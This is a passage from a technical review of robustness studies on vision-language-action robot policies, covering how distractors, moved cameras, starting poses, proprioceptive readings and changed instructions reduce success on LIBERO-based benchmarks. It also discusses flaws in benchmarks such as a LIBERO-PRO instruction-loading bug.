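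With distractors, the gripper came near the right object in 82.9% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 25.2%. Most of the failures therefore occurred even though the gripper had gone to the right part of the table.

Choosing the right object became the main problem when both the instruction and the clutter were confusing. Fang and colleagues asked for a carrot by calling it a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and they put a toy bunny on the table. The policies almost never tried to move the wrong object with either change alone, but did so much more often with both, especially the fine-tuned π0. When the task was to move a carton of orange juice, placing an orange nearby led every model to make many wrong attempts. Any trial in which another object moved counted as a wrong attempt, so some may have been accidental bumps.

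### Seventeen changes in four groups

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 changes on LIBERO in *RobustVLA*, which later appeared at ICLR 2026. They divide the changes into four modalities: the robot's actions, its observations, the environment and the instruction. The table gives the results for π0, which completed 96.0% of trials without any change.

| Group | Changes | Average success | Range |
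|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Two kinds of random noise, a constant offset, sign flips, sudden spikes | 44.5% | 23.0–63.5% |
| Observations | Noise, dead pixels, motion blur, colour changes, rotation, shift | 62.6% | 20.8–93.7% |
| Environment | External force, irrelevant objects, lighting | 74.8% | 37.1–94.3% |
| Instruction | New words, new sentence structure, distracting prompts | 80.9% | 78.7–84.7% |

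Guo and colleagues conclude that actions are the most fragile modality. They attribute this to compounding error. When a policy trains on a fixed dataset, its error can in theory grow with the square of the task's length. A policy that trains by interacting with the environment can learn to correct its mistakes, and its error grows only in proportion to the length.

The ranking partly depends on the scaling method, which sets each disturbance as a percentage of the largest value allowed in its modality. Action noise at 2.5% reduced π0's success to 52.4%, and at 5% the policy failed completely. But 5% noise on every movement and 5% noise on every pixel aren't equally severe in any physical sense. The most damaging change was dead pixels, at 20.8%.

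The external force in the environment group also pushes the arm off course, and it left π0 with a 37.1% success rate. The safer, narrower conclusion is that all six changes that disturbed the arm's motion reduced success to below 64%, while irrelevant objects left it at 93.1% and new lighting at 94.3%.

### Why the distractor results disagree

Guo and colleagues found a small loss with irrelevant objects, as did LIBERO-Plus, and both studies used LIBERO's tasks. Several studies in other settings found much larger losses.

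In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) added 1 to 12 household objects to six simulated tasks, generating 6,000 scenes. They kept at least half of the target visible and left room to grasp it. Success rates fell from 71.1% to 47.0% for π0, from 74.3% to 48.0% for CogACT, another VLA, and from 58.7% to 24.0% for SpatialVLA, a VLA designed for better spatial understanding. In some failures the robot grasped the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon, but many trials also involved collisions. π0 touched a distractor in 84% of scenes and completed the task without touching one in only 9.3%.

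π0 and CogACT had similar averages but often failed on different scenes. π0 solved only about 45% of the scenes that CogACT solved, and the three policies together solved about 67% of all scenes. The paper also says that success was much lower when a distractor partly hid the target, but its figures don't establish this. The rates for partly hidden and fully visible targets add up to the overall success rate, so they are shares of all scenes rather than success rates within each group.

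Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, tested policies in simulated homes without further training there. When at least five distractors surrounded the target, success rates fell by more than half compared with scenes with none nearby. In a sample of 200 scenes, almost all of the drop came from policies approaching or grasping the wrong object. The task was hard even before the clutter increased, and the best policy averaged only 18.0% on it. TiPToP, which combines a vision-language model with a separate planner, did nearly twice as well, but its success rate also fell considerably in clutter.

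*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports the largest drop in success rate. Existing VLAs completed at least 80% of trials with no distractors, but their success rate fell below 10% as distractors were added. All the distractors came from the eight objects used in training.

### One object in many places

Some of this disagreement could come from averaging over distractor positions, if a distractor's effect depends on where it stands. An, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* by adding one irrelevant object and changing only its position. They divided the area where it could stand into a 14 by 14 grid and ran roughly 50 trials per cell.

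To find the dangerous cells, they compared two hypotheses for each one. Under the first, trials fail at the same rate inside the cell as elsewhere. Under the second, they fail more often inside it. If $c_{in}$ of the $n_{in}$ trials inside the cell fail, and $c_{out}$ of the $n_{out}$ trials elsewhere fail, the score is

$$\mathrm{LLR}=\log\frac{\hat p_{in}^{\,c_{in}}(1-\hat p_{in})^{n_{in}-c_{in}}\;\hat p_{out}^{\,c_{out}}(1-\hat p_{out})^{n_{out}-c_{out}}}{\hat p^{\,c}(1-\hat p)^{n-c}}$$

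Each $\hat p$ is the observed failure rate for its group, and $c$, $n$ and $\hat p$ without a subscript refer to all trials. A cell scores zero if its trials fail no more often than the rest. If the overall failure rate is 27%, a cell where 45 of 50 trials fail scores about 44, while a cell where 15 of 50 fail scores about 0.1, which could easily be due to chance.

The high scores formed connected patches, which An and colleagues call positional blind spots. The patches differed between policies. Averaged over all positions, the failure rates on LIBERO were 15% for UniVLA, 27% for π0, 31% for π0.5, 33% for OpenVLA-OFT and 36% for VLA-Adapter, a lightweight VLA. Fine-tuning π0.5 on new demonstrations with the object in the policy's blind spots reduced its failure rate from 31% to 16%. People completed the task in these demonstrations, so it was evidently still possible with the object there.

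An average failure rate can hide such a pattern. If an object causes failure 90% of the time on a fifth of the table and 10% of the time elsewhere, the average is 26%, which describes neither area. Adding objects would also raise the chance that at least one lands in a blind spot. If blind spots cover a share $q$ of the table and $n$ objects land independently at random, that chance is $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.1$, it is 10% with one object, 41% with five and 72% with twelve.

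This would help to explain why crowded scenes cause large losses, but not why the studies disagree. On LIBERO, π0 failed 27% of trials in the blind-spot study and only 6.9% with irrelevant objects in the study by Guo and colleagues. If both studies had spread objects evenly over the same area, their averages should have been similar, however uneven the effect was. The studies probably differed in their tasks, permitted object positions or trained copies of π0. Chen and colleagues also found that π0.5 did better with five extra objects than with one, the opposite of what one would expect from the formula.

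A better explanation is that the studies differ in whether the policy has to choose between objects. The distractors in *LIBERO-Plus* were absent from the training scenes, and the target stayed near its training position. If a policy just returns to that position, clutter can harm it only by blocking the arm or making the image unfamiliar. The small drops in success therefore don't justify the conclusion in *LIBERO-Plus* that the policies focus on the target. In the simulated homes of Guru and colleagues, the target's position varied, and the policies often grasped the wrong object. Where the distractors were also training objects, the policy had learned to fetch every item on the table and had to rely on the instruction to choose.

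The smaller drop in success on the physical robot in 2023 also fits this explanation. Xie and colleagues replaced familiar distractors with new ones, so the robot still faced a kind of scene it had been trained on. With new distractors, a policy trained entirely on demonstrations from the test setting succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations, only about a third of them from that setting. The evidence for this explanation still comes from comparing different robots, policies and tasks. A direct test would keep the policy fixed and vary both the target's position and whether the distractors were objects the policy had learned to fetch.

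## Why a moved camera or a new starting pose breaks policies

Moving the third-person camera leaves the bottle, the basket and the arm where they were, yet in *LIBERO-Plus* it lowered policies' scores by 62 points on average, about as much as a new starting pose did. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attribute the camera's effect to a conversion that the training data don't specify. Images show the scene from the camera's viewpoint, but the demonstrated movements are in the robot's own coordinates, so the policy has to convert between the two. If the camera never moves in training, the network can learn this conversion as a constant, which becomes wrong once the camera moves.

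### A turned camera shifts every position

A worked example gives the size of the error. LIBERO's third-person camera has a vertical field of view of 45°, and the simulated gripper opens 7.9 cm, according to Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, a benchmark that changes only the robot's hardware and set-up. Suppose the image is 224 pixels high and a bottle stands 1 metre from the camera, in the middle of the image. The focal length in pixels is

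$$f=\frac{112}{\tan 22.5^\circ}\approx 270$$

If the camera turns left on the spot by an angle $\theta$, the bottle moves right in the image by $f\tan\theta$, which is 24 pixels for a 5° turn. In the training view, an object at that pixel was 8.7 cm to the right of the middle. A policy that still uses the old conversion from pixels to positions sends the gripper there and misses the bottle. The open gripper has about 1 cm to spare on each side of a 6 cm wide bottle, and a turn of 0.6° uses up that clearance.

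Moving the camera around the scene causes a different error. If the camera moves through an angle $\theta$ around a pivot and keeps facing it, the whole scene appears to have rotated about that pivot, and an object at distance $d$ from the pivot appears $2d\sin(\theta/2)$ away from its true position.

Li, Jiang and colleagues ran this test on a physical arm with five household tasks, such as putting a banana in a basket. They recorded demonstrations from five camera positions, then rotated three test cameras around the robot's base by 5°, 10° and 15°. The policies had no wrist camera. The second column below gives the formula's result for an object 50 cm from the base, and the others give success rates, each over 300 trials.

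| Camera swing | Apparent displacement | π0 | π0 with CamVLA | GR00T N1.7 | GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 cm | 63.3% | 79.0% | 64.7% | 80.7% |
| 5° | 4.4 cm | 53.3% | 68.0% | 52.0% | 72.3% |
| 10° | 8.7 cm | 39.3% | 55.3% | 35.7% | 53.0% |
| 15° | 13.1 cm | 16.0% | 29.3% | 14.7% | 33.0% |

At 5°, the old conversion from pixels to places would miss by 4.4 cm, but π0 lost only 10 points, so it can't have relied on a fixed conversion. Varied training views and feedback probably both helped. The hand shifts in the image along with the object, so a policy that steers by the gap between them gets only the direction wrong. With a 15° error in direction, a 30 cm reach ends 7.8 cm from the target. If the policy then looks again and corrects, it misses by 2.0 cm, and after another correction by 0.5 cm.

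Cui and colleagues tested tolerance to such directional errors without moving the cameras, by rotating every movement command about the vertical axis. At 25°, the average success rate of eight models fell from 93.2% to 27.9%, slightly below the 30.6% they reached when the camera was moved 50° around the scene. Getting new camera images during the task evidently doesn't enable these policies to correct large directional errors.

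CamVLA, the method that Li, Jiang and colleagues propose, makes the hidden conversion explicit. One part of the network predicts the hand's movement as seen from the camera, $\Delta p_{c}$, and another estimates the camera's rotation relative to the robot, $R$. The robot then carries out

$$\Delta p_{b}=R\,\Delta p_{c}$$

The camera's distance doesn't matter, because a movement is the difference between two positions. The table makes the gain in robustness look larger than it is, because CamVLA was already about 16 points better with the cameras in their usual places. At 15°, π0 kept 25% of its original success rate and the CamVLA version kept 37%. At that angle, CamVLA's estimate of the camera's rotation was off by 9.4°.

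Better estimates of the camera's position and angle would not have solved the problem either. In simulation, with training views every 15°, CamVLA completed 51.4% of trials from unseen viewpoints, and 52.3% when given the camera's true position and angle. With training views every 45°, it completed 21.2% and 26.3%. Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute the large loss that remains even with exact geometry to images that look unfamiliar to the network.

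Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) isolate the geometric part more cleanly with a different model, w²VLA, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The model receives the target's location and the skill to perform as separate inputs. For the LIBERO tests, the researchers took the location from the simulator and marked it on each image, so the model didn't have to find the object. On the LIBERO-Plus scenes, it completed 88.6% of trials with no change, 87.0% under new light and 87.5% with new backgrounds, but only 9.8% with a moved camera. The researchers explain that the model learned to convert a location in the image into a hand movement, and that this conversion holds only for the training camera.

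### Repairing the visual features

If unfamiliar visual features cause much of the drop in performance, correcting those features should restore the policy. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this on π0.5. They recorded one demonstration per task from the new viewpoint, froze the parts of the network that process language and produce movements, and trained only a small correction to the visual features.

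Their simplest correction works on the output of the image encoder. The encoder turns each patch of an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, $F$, and the correction rescales and shifts each number:

$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are lists of 2,048 trainable numbers each, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training these roughly 4,000 parameters raised the success rate from 48.5% to 87.1%. A second version, which adjusts layers inside the image encoder with 4.7 million parameters, reached 90.8%, compared with 90.3% for ordinary fine-tuning with 467 million parameters.

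Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is mainly in how the model represents space and that its ability to control the arm is intact. A plot of the features supports part of this conclusion. Features from the new viewpoint form a cluster far from the training features before the correction and next to them afterwards. The theoretical argument adds little, because it assumes that the loss comes only from drifting features. It also measures drift as the distance from a single average of the training features, so removing the drift completely would give the policy nearly the same input for every scene.

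The smaller correction treats every patch of every image alike, so it can shift all encoded positions by one common amount but can't correct one end of the table differently from the other, as a remounted camera requires. It still recovered 39 points, which suggests that most of the loss came from unfamiliar features and not from misplaced objects. That is plausible on LIBERO because its objects barely move between trials.

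Recovery after retraining one component also doesn't prove that the component caused the failure. In *VLA-ZO*, Kim, Kim and Gong (2026) adapted π0.5 to similar camera shifts in two ways. Adjusting the image encoder raised average success from 48.3% to 56.6%, while freezing the encoder and adjusting only the part that produces movements raised it to 58.2%. They used five demonstrations for all 40 tasks and a training method that saves memory by estimating its updates from small random changes, so these success rates aren't comparable with those of Li, Zhang and colleagues. But the two results show that a later stage can learn to compensate for drifted features about as well as the encoder can learn to remove the drift.

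The size of the camera shift matters as much as the method. Without adaptation, π0.5 completed 86.2% of trials under a small shift, 51.4% under a medium one and 7.2% under a large one, so the average of about 48% is close only to the medium-shift result.

### Why a wrist camera helps

A wrist camera stays fixed relative to the gripper even when the third-person camera moves. If the bottle appears left of centre in the wrist image, the hand must always move in the same direction relative to itself, so the learned conversion from image to motion stays valid.

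In *LIBERO-RIG*, Nora, which uses no wrist images, did worst of all when the third-person camera moved. Its success rate, averaged over five sizes of change, fell from 83.8% to 11.6%. π0.5, which has a wrist camera, fell from 96.9% to 74.2%.

This protection depends on the wrist camera staying in place. When Cui and colleagues rotated its bracket by 1° to 15° and shifted it by 2 to 30 millimetres, π0.5 dropped to 67.4%, lower than when the third-person camera moved by 5° to 50°. Training on varied views of the scene didn't help. With a displaced wrist camera, OpenVLA-OFT scored 73.0% without extra training on LIBERO-Plus scenes and 72.3% with it.

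### Starting poses and the arm's own readings

A new starting pose puts the hand off the demonstrated path. This changes how the arm looks in the images, as well as the arm's position readings, called proprioception, which most policies also receive as numbers. In the demonstrations, those numbers are a strong cue for the next movement, because the hand usually made much the same movement each time it reached a given point.

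Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that policies using both images and proprioceptive readings did 15.8% worse than policies using images alone when objects moved between trials. To find out when the readings hurt, they had an image-only policy assemble two parts and switched to the other policy for ten time steps. The switch did little harm while the hand moved steadily, but noticeable harm when the motion had to change and the robot had to locate its target. They attribute this to training. Because the readings are few and precise, using them reduces the training error quickly, and further training then does little to teach the policy to use subtle differences between images.

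A formula by Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, describes the trade-off for policies that receive a noisy measurement of the object's position. Because the demonstrators steer towards the object, the arm's own position also hints at where the object is. The policy gives the measurement the weight

$$\alpha=\frac{V}{V+s^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the measurement's noise and $V$ that of the error in the guess from the arm's position. If the guess is typically off by 1 cm and the measurement by 2 cm, then $\alpha = 1/(1+4) = 0.2$, and the policy largely disregards what it measures. The formula predicted ten new cases with an average error of 0.025. In actual runs, however, a constant error in the measurement had more influence than $\alpha$ implies in all 15 policies that met the study's criteria, because the policy's own movements now determine the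 arm's position.

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed the proprioceptive readings altogether. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. Each cell gives successes out of 30 trials.

| Table height | With readings | Height reading corrected by hand | Without readings | Without readings, two wide-angle wrist cameras |
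|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 72 cm | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 cm | 0 | 30 | 17 | 29 |

In the third column, changing one number while keeping the same images and trained network raised the policy's successes from 0 to 30, so the readings alone caused the failure. The versions with and without readings scored 93.8% and 94.5% on standard LIBERO, so the benchmark did not reveal this failure.

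Removing the readings worked only when the policy predicted hand movements relative to the hand's current position. Versions that predicted absolute hand positions or joint angles still failed every trial when the table height changed. When Zhao and colleagues moved the pen holder 20 cm, a policy without the readings failed every trial if it had an overhead camera but completed 80% of trials without one.

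*When Absolute State Fails* (Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested changes in starting pose with a robot that slides along rails and stands bottles upright on shop shelves. At familiar starting positions, a policy with absolute readings and movements succeeded in 5% of trials, one without rail readings in 20%, and one that measured rail positions from the start of each trial in 50%. At unfamiliar positions, with new bottles too, the rates were 0%, 20% and 25%. Removing the rail readings helped, but the absolute policy barely worked even at familiar positions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much robustness that policy lost.

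The starting pose can also determine which movement the robot makes. Jung and Park (2026), in *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation*, started a simulated humanoid in 17 poses and asked it to pick up an apple. From one pose, it repeatedly favoured its right hand even when the apple lay on its left. Swapping a few right-arm joint angles between two starting poses switched this preference. Adding training poses close to a starting pose from which the robot often failed raised its success rate there from 30% to 75%.

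The readings don't explain every failure, though. When Cui and colleagues added random errors, typically 1 cm and 2°, to the reported hand pose, the average success rate of eight models hardly changed (93.1% against 93.2%). Over all five error strengths, up to 5 cm and 8°, only X-VLA, a model that outputs absolute hand poses, lost more than a point on average, from 97.6% to 92.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Spatial stayed at 97.0% even when they corrupted the readings completely. Chen and colleagues had found large losses from errors in the reported hand position. Some of the disagreement may arise because random noise averages out, which makes it a milder test than a constant offset. π0 also did far better with a changed table height in LIBERO-RIG, where it averaged 86.4% over changes of 1 to 10 cm, than in the pen task, where Zhao and colleagues had trained on a single task at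 a single height. When VLAs fail from new starting poses on LIBERO, an unfamiliar view of the arm or a displaced path is as plausible a cause as the readings.

### Missing perception or a different goal

Moving the camera doesn't change the correct movement, so a policy that returned to a memorized place and took little from its images would keep working, while one that steers by the object's position in the image would fail. w²VLA failed in the second way, since it couldn't turn the target's position into the right movement even when the target was marked for it. A drop in success from a new viewpoint is therefore poor evidence that a policy is aiming for something other than the requested object. It may have the right goal but lack the perception needed to reach it.

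*AnyCamVLA* (2026) supports this reading. It redraws each image as the training camera would have seen it, which takes about 30 milliseconds, and the policy then works from new viewpoints without further training. The redrawing can fail when the new camera is far from the old one or objects hide much of the scene. When it succeeds, the policy must still have the skills it learned, because only the images have changed.

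Restoring the familiar view doesn't show what the policy had learned, because a policy that returns to places from its training would also work again. The supplement by Li, Zhang and colleagues has one relevant case, in which a person moved a blue block while the adapted robot was reaching for it and the arm changed course to grasp it. The supplement gives no count of trials, so the case is only an illustration.

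The failure on the pen task is harder to explain by missing perception. The robot's cameras showed the table at its new height, and the same network failed every time with the uncorrected height reading but succeeded once the researchers corrected it. The policy had learned a shortcut for controlling the hand. Both this shortcut and the humanoid's choice of the wrong hand are faults in how the robot goes about the task, and neither shows that the robot was after a different object.

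## Success rates when the object is moved or the request changes: LIBERO-PRO and later benchmarks

Moving the bottle or asking for the soup instead is a counterfactual change, unlike moving the camera. *LIBERO-PRO* includes both moved objects and changed requests. Zhou and colleagues released it in October 2025 and revised it in May 2026. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on the 40 standard tasks, with 50 trials each, and all three averaged above 90% success in the original scenes. When the objects were moved, OpenVLA failed every trial. π0 failed every trial on 38 tasks and succeeded in 10% of trials on the other two. π0.5 averaged between 8% and 38%, depending on the suite.

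### Five kinds of change

The table shows average success rates on the Goal suite.

| Kind of change | Example | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98% | 92% | 97% |
| Object's appearance | A red cup becomes blue | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| Wording | "Grab" replaces "pick up" | 98% | 93% | 97% |
| Surroundings | Another of LIBERO's five settings | 98% | 39% | 46% |
| Positions | A cup moves relative to a plate | 0% | 0% | 38% |
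| Task | The bowl replaces the bottle as target | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The "OpenVLA" here is probably not the original model, because it scored 93% on LIBERO-Long and the original's published score is 53.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's published score is 94.5%.

Zhou and colleagues call the robustness to new appearances and wording illusory, but these changes don't alter the motion the task requires, so they can't show whether a policy finds the object.

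π0.5's 38% hides two extremes. With the objects moved, it completed 88% to 98% of trials on four Goal tasks, such as putting the cream cheese in the bowl, and none on the other six. In the Spatial suite, it completed at least 90% on two tasks and at most 12% on the rest. This pattern suggests that each task has only one or a few new layouts. The average then rests on roughly ten cases and not on 500 independent trials, and a reversal on two tasks would move it by almost 20 points.

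Zhou and colleagues also varied how far they moved the object. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, while π0.5 had some success up to 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit, but LIBERO's scene files give positions in metres, so the distances are most likely 20 and 40 centimetres.

If that is right, the curve is evidence against the simplest version of memorization, in which the policy always returns to the same point. The gripper has about 1 cm of clearance, so such a policy would fail long before 20 cm. A separate test in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is also evidence against it. When the target moved 10 cm and the instruction stayed the same, π0.5 followed the target, at least approximately, in 25 of 30 trials.

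### Instructions that never reached the policy

Chen, Hou and colleagues also describe a fault in the LIBERO-PRO code. Each altered task has a file containing the new instruction and the new condition for success. The released code reads the success condition from this file but takes the instruction from the file's name, which keeps the original wording. If a task changes from picking up the bottle to picking up the bowl, the policy is still told to pick up the bottle, but the simulator checks whether it picked up the bowl. A policy that followed its instructions perfectly would score zero on such a task. LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

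The fault affects the tests with new wording and new tasks. The scores for moved objects and altered appearances are unaffected, because those tests keep the original instruction. Chen, Hou and colleagues corrected the code and repeated the evaluation with 500 trials per suite. The table gives π0.5's success rates.

| Suite | Objects moved, Zhou and colleagues | Objects moved, Chen, Hou and colleagues | New task, Zhou and colleagues | New task, corrected |
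|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 20% | 46.6% | 1% | 53.0% |
| Object | 17% | 18.2% | 1% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 38% | 34.2% | 2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 8% | 9.4% | 1% | 17.0% |

The near-zero scores for new tasks are therefore almost no evidence of whether the policies follow language. The corrected scores are still poor, though the tasks are feasible. A hand-written program that read the instruction and knew every object's true position completed 90 of 100 trials on the new Object tasks, while π0.5 completed 11%.

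The corrected scores for paraphrased instructions barely differ from the old ones, and π0.5 scores between 90.8% and 99.0%. The original conclusion that paraphrases do little harm was right, even though the released code could not have tested it.

GR00T N1.7, a 2026 model, completed at most 2.2% of the moved-object trials in any suite, so near-total failure isn't confined to the older policies. The gap on the Spatial suite (20% against 46.6%) is what one would expect if a few tasks went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

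No one outside the original group can currently check the results for new surroundings, because the public release lacks the necessary scene files.

### The evidence for memorization

Zhou and colleagues base their claim of memorization partly on tests of one task, "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The policy still completed the task when they replaced the bottle with an unfamiliar but similar one. When they put a can of alphabet soup in its place, the arm made the same movements and tried to pick up the can. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, the arm still fetched the salad dressing.

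The runs with a replaced or missing bottle are the stronger evidence, because the arm went through the motion even though it no longer had a reason to. But the paper doesn't give trial counts for these runs, and all of them used a single task.

The nonsense instruction is weaker evidence for two reasons. It may have gone through the faulty code, in which case the policy would have received the normal instruction. The salad dressing task also belongs to LIBERO-Object, where, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out, each target comes with its own set of other objects, so the scene alone identifies the task.

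Two other groups measured success across all four suites without meaningful instructions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, gave the policies no instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports results with every instruction replaced by a generic command such as "do something".

| Policy and instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
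|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, none | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5, none | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π0.5, generic command | 47.8% | 56.2% | 10.8% | 72.8% |
| π0, none | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π0, generic command | 29.2% | 43.4% | 2.2% | 30.2% |

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT behaves much as the demonstration suggests, but π0 loses more than half its successes. So the claim that policies act the same whatever the instruction holds only for some policies in some suites. π0's low scores don't prove that it understands its instructions, since empty or generic instructions are also unfamiliar and could cause failures for that reason alone.

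On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 score about 10%, which is what a policy would get by always doing the same task out of the ten. These scores also cast doubt on the odd result in *LIBERO-Plus* that blank instructions did serious harm only on LIBERO-Long. In the table, OpenVLA-OFT keeps most of its success on Long but loses nearly all of it on Goal, as expected from the design of the suites.

Zhou and colleagues also combined two instructions the policy could carry out separately, putting the bowl on the stove and turning the stove on, and the policy consistently failed. They conclude that it doesn't understand the tasks, but a policy could fail here because no demonstration covers the transition from one action to the next.

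### A different request in the same scene: LIBERO-CF

Fang, Feng and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to test whether a policy follows a new request when the scene strongly suggests an old one. They keep LIBERO's layouts and assign 50 other feasible tasks. Some use objects that were only background in training, some have different targets, some are longer and have new targets, and some use objects absent from fine-tuning. They record whether the gripper touches the requested object, whether the robot completes the requested task, and whether it completes the original one instead.

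| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

*LIBERO-Plus* had described the same behaviour, a scene shortcut, from recordings of a few tasks. LIBERO-CF counted how often it happens and found that, in most trials, two of the three policies competently did something other than what the instruction asked.

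To see how much the familiar target contributed to the failures, Fang, Feng and colleagues removed it from the scenes of one suite and kept the new instructions. Average success doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%, and π0.5 rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies could evidently carry out many of the new tasks but tended to go for the familiar object when it was there. They still failed 60% of trials without it, so its presence doesn't explain all the failures.

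The group's remedy needs no new demonstrations of the requested tasks. It computes one action chunk with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

Suppose the policy would move the hand 10 cm to the left without an instruction and 4 cm to the right with one. The difference is 14 cm, and with $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, the hand moves 11 cm to the right.

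When a separately trained model without language input supplied $a_{\text{uncond}}$, π0.5's success on the requested tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%, and its completions of the original task fell much more, from 60.9% to 36.2%. The instruction was therefore pushing π0.5 in a useful direction, but too weakly. However, π0.5 often failed the requested task even when it no longer completed the original one, and π0's success hardly changed (9.6% to 10.4%).

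### Harder tests with more varied training: LIBERO-X and LIBERO-Gen

All of these tests use policies fine-tuned on LIBERO's narrow demonstrations. *LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, presented at the robotics conference RSS in 2026) changed the training as well as the test. People recorded 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes by steering a simulated arm. Scenes have six tasks on average, compared with 2.6 in LIBERO, so a scene's appearance no longer determines the task.

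The test has five levels, and each adds a difficulty to those before it. Level 1 shifts objects slightly, and level 2 shifts them further. Level 3 rearranges them, for example by swapping the target with another object, and adds irrelevant objects. Level 4 brings in unfamiliar and easily confused objects, and level 5 rewords the instructions.

| Level | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 | X-VLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
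|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 43.3% | 30.1% | 29.4% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 53.2% | 32.9% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 36.0% | 18.7% | 10.3% | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 24.1% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 18.0% | 9.7% | 4.1% | 5.1% | 4.2% |

Rearranging the objects caused the largest average drop, 12.7 points. The policies kept 57% of their previous success at that step, compared with 68% to 75% at the others. Level 3 combines rearrangement with extra objects, though, so the loss doesn't come from moved targets alone. At level 4, π0.5 completed 28.9% of trials with easily confused objects and 7.2% with unfamiliar ones.

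The low scores at level 1 are weaker evidence of brittleness, because there are only about four demonstrations per task, compared with LIBERO's 50, and a trial ends after 1.1 times the average human's time. Success rose noticeably with a longer limit and levelled off beyond 1.3 times that average.

Wang and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus's training set of more than 20,000 runs, and the model completed 0.9% of trials at level 1. They conclude that varied movements matter more than the amount of data. The comparison can't establish that, because that set also lacked LIBERO-X's tasks.

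*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (ICML 2026) introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that specifies how each test differs from the training data. One tier stays within the training distribution, a second combines familiar elements in new ways, and a third moves to new domains. The best policy, π0.5, completed 64.0% of trials with new spatial combinations but 21.2% with new task combinations.

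π0.5 shows no such gap in the corrected LIBERO-PRO scores, averaging 27% with moved objects and 26% with new tasks. The difficulty of a moved object evidently depends on where the test places it and how varied the policy's training was.

### What a high score is evidence of

Researchers built these benchmarks because high LIBERO scores proved uninformative. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. In March 2026 alone, 79 papers reported results on LIBERO.

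A small network of 90 million parameters, trained with no language input and no robot pretraining, scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100.0% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. It receives the camera images and a learned code for each task, much like the "Task 5" label in the original LIBERO experiments. Its scores on the first three suites are within a point of the best published results. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of kitchen tasks with much more varied scenes, the same kind of network scored 18.8%, compared with a best result of 79.2%.

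A policy can therefore do nearly as well as possible on most of LIBERO without understanding language. Jiang and colleagues add that this doesn't show that the high-scoring VLAs lack understanding, because a capable policy would also score highly.

Most claimed improvements on LIBERO are also hard to verify. Papers usually publish only an average, but whether a gain is statistically significant depends on which individual trials each policy passed. Jiang and colleagues found that only 19.8% of the claimed gains would be significant under every set of trial results consistent with the published averages. The other gains may be real, but the averages aren't enough to establish them.

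Jiang and colleagues object that the altered scenes in *LIBERO-PRO* and *LIBERO-Plus* lie outside the training data, so a drop in success may reflect weak generalization rather than a policy that has adapted too closely to the benchmark. To separate the two, they looked for changes inside the training range. In CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out chains of five instructions, blocks start in varied positions during training but always in the same positions in the official test. When they drew new test positions from the training range, the average number of tasks that X-VLA completed fell from 4.17 to 3.14 out of five. Two older policies completed 0.75 and 0.50 fewer tasks.

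On LIBERO, drawing new starting states with the official procedure changed the success rates of three policies by less than one percentage point, so the policies hadn't overfit to the particular test states. LIBERO's official range of starting states is so narrow that sampling more of them adds nothing, and moving an object substantially puts it outside the training data. The zero success rates on LIBERO-PRO therefore show that the policies don't generalize to new positions, but not that they learned fixed movements.

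### What a zero leaves open

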